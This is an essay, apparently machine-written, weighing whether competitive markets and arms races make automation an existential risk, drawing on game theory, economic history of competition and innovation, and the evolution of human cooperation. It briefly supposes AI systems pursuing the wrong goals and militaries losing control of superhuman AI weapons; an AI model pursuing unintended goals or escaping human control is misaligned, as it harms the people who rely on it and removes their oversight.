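# Do Competitive Economies Turn Automation into an Existential Risk? The Debate over Human Cooperation and Competition

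## The claim, its four parts and the rival view

Writers on existential risk disagree about how competition affects humanity's chances of survival. Some believe that people are cooperative by nature but that markets and arms races force them to compete, and that this competition becomes more dangerous as machines replace people. Others credit competition with most of humanity's gains in knowledge and wealth, and fear what an authority strong enough to suppress it would do. They disagree partly about facts, such as how people behave when money is at stake, and partly about predictions that nobody can yet check.

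An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition in *Existential Risk*, which refers to intelligent life from Earth. A war that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild. Automation is the replacement of human labour or human decisions by machines, including AI systems. Cooperation means bearing a cost, or giving up a gain, so that others or the group benefit. A competitive structure is an arrangement, such as a market or an arms race, in which those who hold back lose ground to those who do not. An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the one who takes it, as when a factory's smoke dirties a neighbour's washing.

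### What the advocates claim

Most of the claim was published before the recent wave of AI. Cottey (2018), in *Environment change, economy change and reducing conflict at source*, argues that most small everyday actions are part of an under-reported web of cooperation. After Hurricane Katrina, for example, residents of New Orleans and outside volunteers helped one another spontaneously, but news reports focused on anti-social behaviour. Cottey blames much of the world's strife on "economics-as-usual", the growth-seeking, market-oriented system that has dominated since about 1980. In Cottey's account, labour-saving machines took over much heavy and tedious work under that system but did not relieve the stress of either the employed or the unemployed.

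Cottey names nuclear weapons and climate change as existential threats, not automation. The case for blaming competitive economies is stronger for climate change, because growth tends to cancel out gains in efficiency. More efficient steam engines, for example, led Victorian Britain to burn more coal. The case is weak for nuclear arsenals, which states build for reasons that have little to do with markets.

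The former British diplomat Craig Murray (2025), in *AI and the Urgent Need for a Politics of Altruism*, which ZNetwork reprinted, starts from the premise that humans are "naturally cooperative creatures" and that no complex civilisation could exist without altruism. He argues that since the Reagan and Thatcher years, states have taught people that selfishness is normal and have helped the rich to accumulate wealth. He expects AI to replace investment managers, insurance underwriters and many administrators. Producing as much with less labour should benefit everyone, but in such an unequal society Murray expects billionaires to take the gains and the unemployed to fall into desperate poverty, a grim outcome that would still fall short of extinction.

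Other writers assert that competition makes catastrophe inevitable. Civilization Emerging's *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk*, an undated web essay, says, "Rivalrous (win-lose) games multiplied by exponential technology self terminate." Schmachtenberger, in *How Not to Go Extinct*, concludes that people must either find a way out of rivalry or die out. A pseudonymous forum writer, A. Nobody, expects humanity to lose control of AI through "structural forces baked into capitalism, geopolitics, and technological competition", even if nobody acts maliciously. To test these claims, a reader has to break them into parts.

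### Four premises

The full argument has four steps:

1. People have a disposition to cooperate.
2. Competitive structures make them act otherwise.
3. Automation strengthens those structures, or removes the human restraints on them.
4. The result could be existential, and not merely harmful.

The danger does not depend on the first premise, that people are cooperative underneath, because selfish people would race too, and probably sooner. The remedy does depend on it. If people are cooperative, changing the structure should be enough to change how they behave, but if they are not, rivalry will come back in some other form.

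The second premise concerns whether better behaviour by one person would prevent the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, distinguish harms that a more careful engineer or a less malicious user would have prevented from harms that would remain about as likely whoever had the job. They compare the second kind to an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope matters more than what triggers the slide. Their example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car detected her early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an over-sensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the unit. The pressure came partly from the market and partly from inside the company, and we cannot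 tell from one crash how much each contributed.

The third premise joins two mechanisms that can operate separately. The first is cost. The forum post *Capitalism is only the first of our problems* describes an employer who must choose the cheaper AI worker or lose the market to someone who will. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, compare a firm that refuses AI to a clothing company still using manual looms. The second mechanism is the loss of people who might refuse. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning of incoming American missiles, judged it false and did not pass it on. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a machine in his place could have started a nuclear war. This mechanism can operate without anyone losing a job, as long as the person with doubts is no longer part of the decision.

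### Two firms, care and haste

A simple game shows how the second premise could be true even if people are decent. Two firms are developing the same product, and each can be careful or hasty. If both are careful, each earns 3. If both are hasty, they spoil the market for each other and earn 1 each. If only one is hasty, it finishes first and earns 5, while its careful rival earns nothing.

| | Firm B is careful | Firm B is hasty |
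|---|---|---|
| **Firm A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **Firm A is hasty** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Haste brings firm A 5 instead of 3 if firm B is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if B is hasty. Haste is better either way, so A does not need to guess what B will do. B reasons the same way, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the name comes from a later story about two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess.

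The dilemma arises for people with any goals, not only for greedy people, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out. Suppose that A's owner gives all profits to a children's hospital and B's owner gives all profits to housing for the poor. Haste still raises more for the hospital whatever B does, and more for housing whatever A does, so both owners rush and each cause gets less than if neither had rushed.

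Both owners will choose care if each values the other's gains enough. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, models this by adding to each player's own payoff some fraction of the rival's. In the game above, when B is careful, care is worth 3 plus that fraction of 3 to A's owner, and haste is worth 5, so care is better only if the fraction is above two-thirds. When B is hasty, care is worth the fraction of 5, and haste is worth 1 plus the fraction, so the threshold is a quarter. An owner who values a rival's pound at less than 25p will always choose haste, and many kind people in business value it at less than that. Between a quarter and two-thirds, each owner would choose care against a hasty rival but exploit a careful one. Above two-thirds, care is the best choice whatever the rival does.

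Change the payoffs and the same people behave differently. Let the lone hasty firm earn 4 instead of 5, and let its careful rival lose 2. An owner who gives the rival's payoff half the weight of her own now prefers care if she expects care, and haste if she expects haste. Both outcomes can sustain themselves. Hashidate shows that where the fear of exploitation outweighs the temptation to exploit, as it does here, beliefs about the other side can settle which outcome occurs, even when the payoffs are identical. So "competitive structure" covers a range of situations, some of which trust can fix and some of which it can't. (Firms that meet repeatedly also have the option of punishing haste next time.)

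The table leaves out everyone outside the two firms. If each hasty firm also does 4 units of harm to bystanders, the world gains 6 when both firms are careful and loses 6 when both are hasty. But this harm doesn't change either owner's earnings, so haste remains the more profitable choice. An owner who cares about bystanders may still choose haste if she believes that her rival will be hasty anyway and that one hasty firm is nearly as dangerous as two. If she held back, she would expect to lose the business and make the public only slightly safer.

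The argument is harder to extend to existential risk, because an owner who dies along with everyone else has not shifted the harm onto others. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine military leaders who face a 10 percent chance of losing control of superhuman AI weapons if they automate and a 99 percent chance of losing a war if they don't, and think rational leaders might accept the gamble. On those invented figures, it makes sense only to a leader who regards extinction as less than about ten times as bad as defeat. Some wartime leaders may have felt that way, but it would be strange for an owner to feel that way about losing market share. The argument about firms therefore depends more on owners who underestimate the danger or think their own restraint would not reduce it.

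### The case for competition

Defenders of competition begin by arguing that people can serve one another without altruism, a point Murray's essay omits. Adam Smith observed in the eighteenth century that we owe our dinner to the self-interest of the butcher and the baker. The forum essay *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* explains that a baker who makes tastier or cheaper bread earns more and feeds the neighbourhood better. If that is right, the existence of a complex civilisation is weak evidence for the first premise, since much of what looks like large-scale cooperation is trade.

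Trade has to overcome its own prisoner's dilemma. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill and Rose each prefer the other's cap, but each would do best by receiving a cap and handing nothing over. Working markets overcome this through contracts and courts or through reputation. But the public should sometimes want defection. If we relabel "care" as "a high price" and "haste" as "a low price", the two firms in the table become a cartel, and their customers gain when it collapses.

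Two further arguments for competition concern error and power. When several firms try different methods, customers can compare the results and leave a firm that got it wrong. A sole supplier may persist in a mistake for years because nobody can see the alternative. Competition also gives people somewhere else to go. An authority that stopped every firm and state from competing would need the means to inspect and punish all of them, and if it turned tyrannical, no rival would be left to resist it. A tyranny that could never end would itself meet the definition of an existential catastrophe. Even Murray reports a similar fear from the WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange, who worried in prison that AI's demand for resources would centralise power.

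This is a strong case. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* accepts that profit and the wider good can diverge, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that competition gives consumers more useful products. Learning from error works when somebody survives the error and can see who made it, so it works well for bread, tolerably for cars, and not at all for a mistake that nobody survives. The two sides disagree about how many of the mistakes that competing AI developers might make are of that last kind.

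### Nature and structure together

Human nature and the economic system can both be to blame, though people often argue as if it must be one or the other. The example of the two kind owners shows that a structure can trap cooperative people. Cooperation within a group can also feed rivalry between groups, because a group whose members make sacrifices for one another is a more formidable opponent. No country could build a nuclear arsenal without thousands of people working together loyally. The trap can also arise without capitalism. The Soviet Union had a planned economy but still took part in the arms race, and by Hendrycks and colleagues' account neither superpower wanted the danger that the race produced.

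Each premise needs a different kind of evidence. The disposition to cooperate can be studied through experiments in which strangers can help or cheat each other for real money, fieldwork in different societies, and research on human evolution. The effect of structures is easiest to see when similar people face different rules. If people in highly competitive industries behave ruthlessly, that proves little, since ruthless people may choose those industries. For automation, economists can measure what firms do when machines become cheaper and can model whether competition leads them to automate more than they would jointly choose, but job losses alone would not show that any restraint had disappeared.

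The fourth premise is the hardest to test because nobody has observed an existential catastrophe, so writers use scenarios instead. In one from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), governments agree to limit automation, one country cheats, and the economies of the countries that comply shrink. The scenario is coherent, but it assumes that a country gains by cheating and that nobody can detect or punish it in time. Those assumptions are most of what is in dispute. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, agree that extinction would not require hostile machines, but they treat competitive deployment as one pathway alongside misuse, organisational failure and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

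Expert opinion offers a rough check. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 AI risks over three anonymous rounds in late 2025. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race between developers or states, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest expected severity. The experts gave it a 16.6 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if current practices continued. But "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or 100 billion dollars of losses, both far short of extinction. The survey also gives some support to the defenders of competition. Power centralisation was among the five most severe risks too, and the experts put its chance of catastrophe above 10 percent even with pragmatic safeguards, while the chance for competitive dynamics fell below 10 percent.

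## How competition came to be seen as the source of progress

The competition-based account of progress is the view that rivalry between firms, states or ideas is the main cause of rising knowledge and wealth. Economists developed it over about 250 years, but they meant different things by competition. Some meant shops undercutting one another on price. Others meant inventions replacing old products, or a way to discover what nobody yet knows. An argument that holds for one kind of competition may not hold for the others.

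### Smith and Marx

Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) starts with specialisation. Smith estimated that ten workers who split pin-making into separate tasks could make about 48,000 pins a day, while a man working alone might not make twenty. People can specialise like this only if they can exchange what they make for the other things they need. Competition keeps the price down. When pins are scarce, their price rises and pin-makers earn unusually high profits. Other people then start making pins, and the price falls until the extra profit is gone. The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), the English translation of a 1968 lecture, calls this negative feedback, which is also how a thermostat works.

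Smith warned that people in the same trade seldom meet without plotting to raise prices, so their self-interest serves the public only while customers can go elsewhere. Later economists added two more benefits of competition, which Griffith and Van Reenen (2021) describe in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*. One is that managers who fear bankruptcy work harder; the economist John Hicks joked that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life." The other is that well-run firms take business from badly run ones.

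Karl Marx agreed that competition made industry more productive. In the *Communist Manifesto* (1848), Marx and Friedrich Engels credited the capitalist class with creating greater productive forces than all earlier generations combined. But unlike Smith, who saw mutual benefit in competition, Marx saw it as a form of compulsion. *Capital* (1867) explains why it leaves a factory owner so little choice about whether to adopt machines.

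Marx's argument can be illustrated with invented prices, although he counted in hours of labour. Suppose a roll of cloth costs £10 to make and sells for £11. One owner buys a power loom, cuts the cost to £8 and sells at £10.50, which takes customers from the other owners and still earns £2.50 a roll. The others must buy looms or close. Once they all have looms, competition pushes the price down to about £9. The owners are back to a profit of £1 a roll, the customer saves £2, and each roll needs fewer weavers. Marx stressed that this did not depend on the good or ill will of the individual owner. He was stating the second premise of the existential-risk argument, that structures override dispositions, about 150 years before anyone applied it to AI. Economists have recently modelled a related trap, in which competing firms automate more than they would jointly choose.

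Hayek describes the same force with approval. Competition is "a kind of impersonal coercion" that makes people change their habits when no command could, because anyone who depends on the market must copy an improvement or lose income. Hayek also thought that the share of people willing to try something new was much the same everywhere, and that places differed in what others allowed these people to do. Hayek, a leading defender of competition, and Marx, its most famous critic, thus both explained behaviour by the system people lived in, but they disagreed about who gained. Marx expected machines to throw people out of work and the unemployed to hold down everyone else's wages. Wages in the industrial countries have risen several times over since 1867, which counts heavily against Marx's prediction, but the machines of that period still needed many people to run them.

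### Schumpeter and the reward for inventing

Smith's feedback explains why pins get cheaper better than it explains where new products come from, a question the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter took up in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). He thought that competition from new products or methods that destroy the value of old ones mattered far more than price cuts, and called it creative destruction. For example, a second grocer on the same street is a nuisance to the first, but a supermarket can put both out of business.

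It follows that too much competition could slow progress. Research costs money, and a firm whose rivals copy its invention the next day will never earn that money back. Schumpeter therefore defended large firms and temporary monopolies, and compared their protections to the brakes that let a driver go faster. Some evidence supports his view of large firms. *Schumpeter's Vindication* (2025), from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, cites a review of 95 studies and 655 estimates in which larger firms were more innovative on average. But large firms can compete fiercely with each other, so this finding doesn't show that firms innovate more when they are safe from rivals.

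Kenneth Arrow gave the opposite argument in 1962. A monopolist who earns 6 a year and would earn 10 with a better product gains only 4 from inventing it, because most of the new profit replaces profit it already has. An outsider who could use the invention to take over the market gains the full 10. Twenty years later Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed that the monopolist could still have more to gain. If an outsider's invention would leave two firms earning 3 each, the outsider gains 3 by inventing first, but the monopolist gains 7, because it avoids losing 3 of its 6 and adds another 4. By the 1980s theory could support either side, depending on how the invention affected the existing firm.

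### Hayek on what nobody knows

Hayek's case for competition is mainly about information. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) describes what happens when tin becomes scarce, perhaps because a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for it. The few people who know about it bid up the price. Other users of tin respond to the higher price by using less or switching to a substitute, whose price then rises, so its users economise too. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, though hardly any of them know what happened to the tin. A planning office would first have to collect all this knowledge, and much of it is too local or short-lived to appear in statistics. One of Hayek's examples is the shipper who makes a living by filling the empty holds of tramp steamers.

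In the 1968 lecture, Hayek adds that competition creates knowledge as well as passing it on. Just as nobody would hold a race if they knew the winner beforehand, firms compete because nobody knows which product or method is best. They find out when some of them turn out to be wrong. Hayek acknowledges that the benefits of competition come from "frustrating certain intentions and disappointing certain expectations." Witt (2013), in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, also distinguishes the claim that competition uses scattered knowledge from the claim that it produces new knowledge.

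Hayek admits that this theory is hard to test. If we don't know what there was to discover, we can't measure how much of it people discovered through competition. We can only compare societies that rely on competition with societies that don't, and Hayek thought the historical record strongly favored competition. The contrast between West and East Germany is good evidence that he was right about markets and central planning. It is much weaker evidence on whether a market economy should have more competition, or whether one dangerous industry should have less.

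Hayek conceded that a well-chosen body of experts might have the best scientific knowledge available. This bears on dangerous industries, because knowing whether a new technology could kill everyone is closer to scientific knowledge than to knowing which steamers have empty holds. The price of tin rises because somebody has felt the shortage, but no trader has yet lost money from a catastrophe that has never happened.

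### Rival states and the market for ideas

In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), the economic historian Joel Mokyr extends the argument from firms to states and scholars. Early modern Europe had many rulers but a single community of scholars, who read the same books and wrote to one another across borders. A ruler who silenced a scholar might lose him to a neighbouring state. Descartes worked for years in the Dutch Republic, and Hobbes wrote *Leviathan* in Paris. Scholars also competed for patrons and reputation in what Mokyr calls a market for ideas. They could win a reputation only by letting others see their work, so their rivalry spread knowledge.

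Rivalry is only part of Mokyr's explanation of economic growth. *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), the Nobel Prize's popular account of the research behind that year's economics prize, concentrates on how practical and scientific knowledge came to support each other. Before the Industrial Revolution, craftsmen often knew that a method worked without knowing why, and philosophers who studied nature paid little attention to craftsmen. Once the two groups were in contact, an understanding of atmospheric pressure helped engineers improve the steam engine. Britain also had skilled artisans who could build what others designed, and a Parliament where interest groups could compromise instead of blocking change. Much of this is sharing and bargaining, so Mokyr's work supports a pure competition account less than the phrase "market for ideas" suggests.

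European states also competed by fighting. The Thirty Years' War killed millions of people between 1618 and 1648, and Europe recovered. States that fought as readily with nuclear weapons might not recover, so we can't assume that rivalry between states would still bring more good than harm.

### The growth model of Aghion and Howitt

Schumpeter's idea stayed largely descriptive for fifty years, according to a VoxEU column (2025). Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt built a mathematical model of it in 1992. In their model, the firm with the best product holds a patent and can charge more than its costs. The patent stops rivals from copying the product but not from inventing a better one, so other firms do research, hoping to take the lead. Whoever succeeds becomes the new monopolist, and the process repeats.

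How much a firm will spend on research depends on how much the lead is worth and how long it will last. In a simple version of the model,

value of the lead = yearly profit ÷ (interest rate + yearly chance of losing the lead).

If a firm's lead brings in £10 million a year, the interest rate is 5 percent and nobody is trying to overtake, the lead is worth £200 million. If rivals have a 15 percent chance of overtaking each year, it is worth £50 million, and at 45 percent only £20 million. The prospect of more research by rivals therefore discourages firms from doing research, because the next winner would lose the lead sooner. Firms add researchers until another one would cost as much as the firm could expect to gain from the extra research. That balance determines how often inventions arrive and so how fast the economy grows. If each invention improves on the last by 10 percent and a new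 one arrives every five years on average, the economy grows by about 2 percent a year, which is enough to double incomes within a working life.

Firms may not innovate at the pace that is best for society. An inventor loses the profits when a better product comes along, but later inventors can still build on the idea, so society gains more than the inventor does. This makes research too slow. Business stealing, in which a new product takes profit from a rival's, has the opposite effect. Suppose that a new phone is worth only £1 million a year more to customers than the old one but captures £10 million of the old phone's yearly profit. Its maker has a strong reason to develop it, though most of the reward is a transfer from another firm. So, as the Nobel Prize account puts it, "technological development can be too rapid and growth too high."

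The model therefore gives some support to critics of competition, even though it doesn't account for danger. Griffith and Van Reenen report that most empirical studies find the benefit to later inventors larger than the business stealing, which would mean that firms do too little research overall. That is probably right for ordinary products. But the comparison weighs only useful knowledge against rivals' lost profits and leaves out any small chance of catastrophe, so we can't use it to decide how fast to develop a technology that might be catastrophic.

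### Can there be too much competition?

In the 1992 model, fiercer competition between products lowered profits and so slowed innovation, but studies of British firms in the 1990s found that more competitive industries innovated more. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, tried to reconcile the two. They studied 311 firms in 17 industries, all listed on the London Stock Exchange, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by counting the firms' American patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often.

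To measure competition, they subtracted each firm's cost of capital from its operating profit and divided by its sales. They then averaged these figures across the industry and subtracted the average from one. An industry whose firms keep 5p of every pound of sales after these costs scores 0.95, and a score of 1 means that competition has eliminated all profit beyond the cost of capital. When they plotted patents against this score, they got an upside-down U. Innovation rose with competition up to a score of about 0.95, the score of the typical industry, and then fell.

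A successful invention raises profits, which makes an industry look less competitive, so the plot alone could be misleading. Aghion and colleagues therefore used policy changes from outside the industries, such as the privatisations under Margaret Thatcher and the European single market, and the shape hardly changed. They found the same shape when they used research spending instead of patents, but the sample was smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

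They explain the curve with a model of a two-firm industry. Sometimes the firms are level, and sometimes one is a step ahead. Suppose a leader earns 10 and a laggard earns nothing. When the firms are level, their earnings depend on how hard they compete. They earn 5 each if they avoid a price war and nothing if they fight one.

| | Gain to a level firm from pulling ahead | Immediate gain to a laggard from drawing level |
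|---|---|---|
| **Mild competition** | 5 (from 5 to 10) | 5 (from 0 to 5) |
| **Fierce competition** | 10 (from 0 to 10) | 0 (from 0 to 0) |

Fierce competition gives firms at the same technological level more reason to innovate, because getting ahead is their only way out of the price war. Aghion and colleagues call this the escape-competition effect. Competition gives a firm that has fallen behind less reason to innovate, because catching up only brings it into the price war, with a chance to pull ahead later. They call this the Schumpeterian effect.

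The curve bends because competition also changes how many industries are level. Under mild competition, level firms feel little pressure to pull ahead and laggards are keen to catch up, so most industries are level most of the time, and more competition pushes their firms to innovate. Under fierce competition, level firms soon pull apart and laggards are slow to close the gap. Most industries then consist of a leader and a discouraged laggard, and more competition makes the laggard's position worse. The curve doesn't have to bend, however. Innovation rises steadily with competition if laggards can copy the leader very easily, and falls steadily if copying is very hard.

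Researchers have since found most of these shapes. Studies of France, Switzerland, the Netherlands and South Africa support the inverted U. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, found a mildly negative relationship among American manufacturers and suggested that British rivals might have been closer to one another in technology than American ones. A Spanish study found a positive relationship, perhaps because laggards there had to innovate to avoid bankruptcy. Griffith, who co-wrote the 2005 paper, and Van Reenen think that the inverted U "has held up reasonably well" and that the link between competition and innovation is more often positive than negative. They also describe two American studies with opposite results. Innovation rose after the government broke up the telephone company AT&T, but firms in price-fixing cartels innovated more while the cartels lasted.

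The statistician Andrew Gelman raised a more basic doubt in *Questions about statistical claims in paper from recent Nobel prize winners* (2025). The original data points appear to rise and then flatten out, but the 2005 paper fitted a quadratic, a curve that must eventually turn back and cannot level off. In his reanalysis, *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"* (2025), Gelman used a more flexible curve and still found a rise followed by a fall, with a probability of over 99 percent. But that result assumes that the curve has the same shape in all 17 industries, from furniture to telecommunications. I would not expect it to, and the theory does not predict it either, since in the theory the shape depends on how easily laggards can copy.

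More recent evidence supports half of the explanation. *Competition and the value of innovation* (2025) reports that when two firms announced a merger, patents granted just afterward to other firms in the industry were worth 2.8 percent more. Competition seems to reduce the reward for an invention, though a smaller reward need not mean fewer inventions. All of these studies measure how much firms innovate, not how dangerous the innovations are, so even a perfectly reliable curve would not settle the argument about existential risk.

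In October 2025 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave half of the economics Nobel to Mokyr and the other half to Aghion and Howitt. The academy's *They show how new technology can drive sustained growth* (2025) credits Mokyr with identifying what sustained growth requires, and Aghion and Howitt with the theory of growth through creative destruction. The Nobel Prize account also mentions the inverted U, the theory's implication that too few competitors and too many are both bad for innovation, though this was not the reason for the prize. The academy worried most about established firms and interest groups that block newcomers. That supports the defenders of competition, who fear entrenched power, but the academy did not endorse competition without limits.

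### Trade as cooperation

Some defenders of markets deny that we must choose between competition and cooperation. An essay from Human Progress, a website that promotes economic freedom, calls capitalism one of the most cooperative human activities. Strangers trade over vast distances, guided by prices and by one another's reputations, and people who deal with each other repeatedly have good reason to be trustworthy. On this view, rivals such as Amazon and the bookshops compete for the chance to cooperate with customers.

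This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a market economy consists of people fighting. It is a weaker reply to the argument about existential risk, partly because a baker who sells bread at a profit sacrifices nothing for anyone. A trader who could safely cheat a stranger but doesn't is cooperating in the stricter sense of giving something up for someone else, and markets would work badly without such people. Researchers have used experiments to study a separate question, whether trading makes people kinder or more selfish.

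The reply also leaves out bystanders, whom a buyer and a seller can endanger while cooperating perfectly with each other.

### Errors that nobody survives

The case for competition relies on three assumptions, usually unstated: that people survive their errors, that losers bear their own losses, and that prices reflect the main harms. These assumptions held fairly well when Netflix beat Blockbuster. Blockbuster's owners lost their investment, its customers found something they liked better, and other firms could see what had gone wrong.

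The assumption about losers often fails in ordinary life. Workers lose their jobs when a firm closes, though they did not choose its strategy, and the Nobel Prize account suggests protecting the workers instead of the jobs. Prices also often leave out harms such as pollution and antibiotic resistance. Mokyr argues that such side effects can set off a search for solutions, so that technology corrects itself, although the same account adds that this often takes well-designed policy. For example, chemists worked out in the 1970s that a common group of refrigerants could destroy the ozone layer, governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, and chemical companies went on to sell substitutes.

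A risk of extinction also severely violates these two assumptions. Suppose a firm worth £1 billion takes a 1 percent chance of doing £1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is £10 billion, but the firm can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is only £10 million. If the harm is extinction, no one would survive to sue the firm. In principle, a government could deal with this by charging the firm £10 billion in advance.

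But the government would have to know that the chance was 1 percent, and here the assumption that people survive their errors matters most. Insurers know how often houses burn down because many have. No one can learn the frequency of extinction that way. Taxes and liability rules can make up for a missing price, but without that experience we don't know what the price should be.

Competition can still help against large dangers, because smaller failures often come before disasters. In 1954 two Comets, the first type of jet airliner in passenger service, broke up in the air, killing everyone on board. Investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue, and rival manufacturers used what they learned to build safer jets. If dangerous AI systems also fail in small ways first, several firms with different methods may learn to prevent the large failures sooner than one firm would. But they have to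 stop and investigate, and a firm that does so may lose its lead to one that doesn't.

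## Whether people evolved to cooperate

Biologists have long argued about whether people are cooperative by nature. The Russian naturalist and anarchist Peter Kropotkin wrote the best-known early case for cooperation, in reply to the English biologist Thomas Henry Huxley.

### Kropotkin and Huxley

Charles Darwin argued that useful inherited traits spread because the animals that have them leave more offspring. Social Darwinists concluded that ruthless competition between people was natural and therefore good. In *The Struggle for Existence in Human Society*, Huxley (1888) agreed that it was natural but did not admire it, writing that to a moralist the animal world is "on about the same level as a gladiator's show." He thought that early people, outside their families, lived in a "Hobbesian war of each against all", after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who believed that life without a ruler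 would be violent and short. In Huxley's view, people created society by agreeing to limit this struggle, so cooperation was an escape from nature.

According to Kinna's *Kropotkin and Huxley*, Kropotkin published the first of his replies in September 1890 and later collected them in *Mutual Aid* (1902). In it he recalled his youthful journeys in Siberia and Manchuria, where he had seen animals struggle against a terrible climate far more than against one another. In such places, a herd that migrates together may survive a winter that would kill a lone animal. Kropotkin accepted that animals also compete, but he called competition "always injurious to the species" and urged people to combine, as the most successful animals do.

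Kropotkin's argument is weak where it appeals to the benefit of the species. If the adults in a herd form a ring to keep wolves away from the young, an adult that hides in the middle gets the protection without the risk. It will probably leave more offspring than the others, and if those offspring inherit its caution, the ring may eventually disappear. Every animal would then be worse off, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Kropotkin had good evidence that animals cooperate, but he still had to explain why freeloaders don't take over.

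### How cooperation can survive freeloaders

The biologist William Hamilton gave one explanation in 1964. A gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread because the relatives may carry the same gene. Hamilton's rule says that selection favours helping when

relatedness × benefit to the relative > cost to the helper,

where we count benefits and costs in surviving offspring. Relatedness is one-half for full siblings and one-eighth for first cousins. Suppose that a woman feeds a relative's children, and as a result raises 0.4 fewer children herself while the relative raises one more. If the relative is her sister, the left side is 0.5 and selection favours the help. If it is her cousin, the left side is only 0.125 and selection works against it.

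This explains a lot about families and bees but less about human groups. Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at the University of Cambridge, reports in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that in many hunter-gatherer bands fewer than one member in ten is a close relative of the others.

Unrelated people can still gain by helping each other in turn, as Robert Trivers argued in 1971. Meat may be worth three times as much to a hungry neighbour as to a well-fed hunter. If the hunter loses 1 unit of benefit by giving it away and the neighbour gains 3, and a returned favour would be worth 3 to the hunter, then the hunter gains on average whenever the chance that the neighbour returns the favour is better than one in three. The two must be likely to meet again, and each must be able to recognise a cheat and stop helping them. The Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari keep up gift-giving partnerships over distances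 of up to 200 kilometres. Kemp compares these to an insurance policy, because a family hit by drought can stay with its partners.

Reputation extends this to people who may never meet again. If others hear that a hunter was generous, they may help him later even though he never helped them. In the example above, the chance that they hear of it and reward him must again be above one in three. This kind of cooperation therefore depends heavily on gossip, and it weakens when people can act in secret or move somewhere new.

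The most disputed explanation is selection between groups. In a simple example with two groups of 100 people, each person leaves one child, plus a fraction of a child equal to the share of cooperators in their group, minus a tenth of a child if they cooperate.

| | Cooperators at the start | Cooperators among the children |
|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 80 of 100 (80%) | 136 of 172 (79%) |
| **Group B** | 20 of 100 (20%) | 22 of 118 (19%) |
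| **Both groups** | 100 of 200 (50%) | 158 of 290 (54%) |

Cooperators lose ground inside each group but gain overall, because groups with more of them grow faster. The gain doesn't last unless the groups stay different, and migration and intermarriage soon mix their genes. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson therefore argue that the process works mainly on culture. Newcomers adopt local customs, and neighbours punish those who don't, so groups can keep different customs for centuries even while they exchange members. A custom of sharing can then spread because groups that have it grow, conquer others or attract imitators. If this is right, competition between groups produced much of the cooperation inside them, which counts against treating the two as opposites.

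### Foragers who restrain bullies

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm found that foragers, people who live by hunting and gathering, stay roughly equal on purpose. When a man tries to dominate a band, the others tease, shame or gossip about him. If that fails, they may expel him or, in the worst cases, kill him. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the weaker members join together to dominate the strong.

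Among the Ju/'hoansi, people insult a good hunter's meat to keep him from becoming proud. Kemp also retells the story of a hunter named /Twa, who had killed three people. The men of the group shot him with poisoned arrows, and then all the men and women stabbed the body with spears, to share the responsibility.

Boehm's evidence supports the first premise only in part. Foragers value equality enough to take risks for it, but they would not need these customs if nobody wanted to dominate. The primatologist Richard Wrangham says people are much less prone than chimpanzees to violent outbursts, but fully capable of planned killing. He believes both traits arose because groups executed hot-tempered bullies for thousands of generations, which would have bred calmer people who were good at planning executions.

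Some archaeologists and anthropologists doubt that early people had one typical way of life. In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), David Graeber and David Wengrow argue that prehistoric societies ranged "from extreme egalitarianism to chattel slavery", in the words of Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*. A hostile review in Times Higher Education, *The Dawn of Everything, by David Graeber and David Wengrow*, objects that the story starts far too late, leaving out tens of thousands of years of earlier African culture. The objection is fair, because slave-holding foragers of recent centuries are weak evidence of how people lived in Africa 100,000 years ago. Kemp prefers to compare early people with nomadic foragers who live in a similar way, such as the Ju/'hoansi and the Hadza of Tanzania. But these groups have long had farmers and states for neighbours, so this comparison is uncertain too.

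### The dispute over prehistoric violence

If Huxley was right about early human life, prehistoric skeletons should show many violent deaths. Steven Pinker estimated in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that about 15 percent of people in prehistoric societies died by violence. In 2009, the economist Samuel Bowles had estimated about 14 percent, based on archaeological sites and studies of recent foragers.

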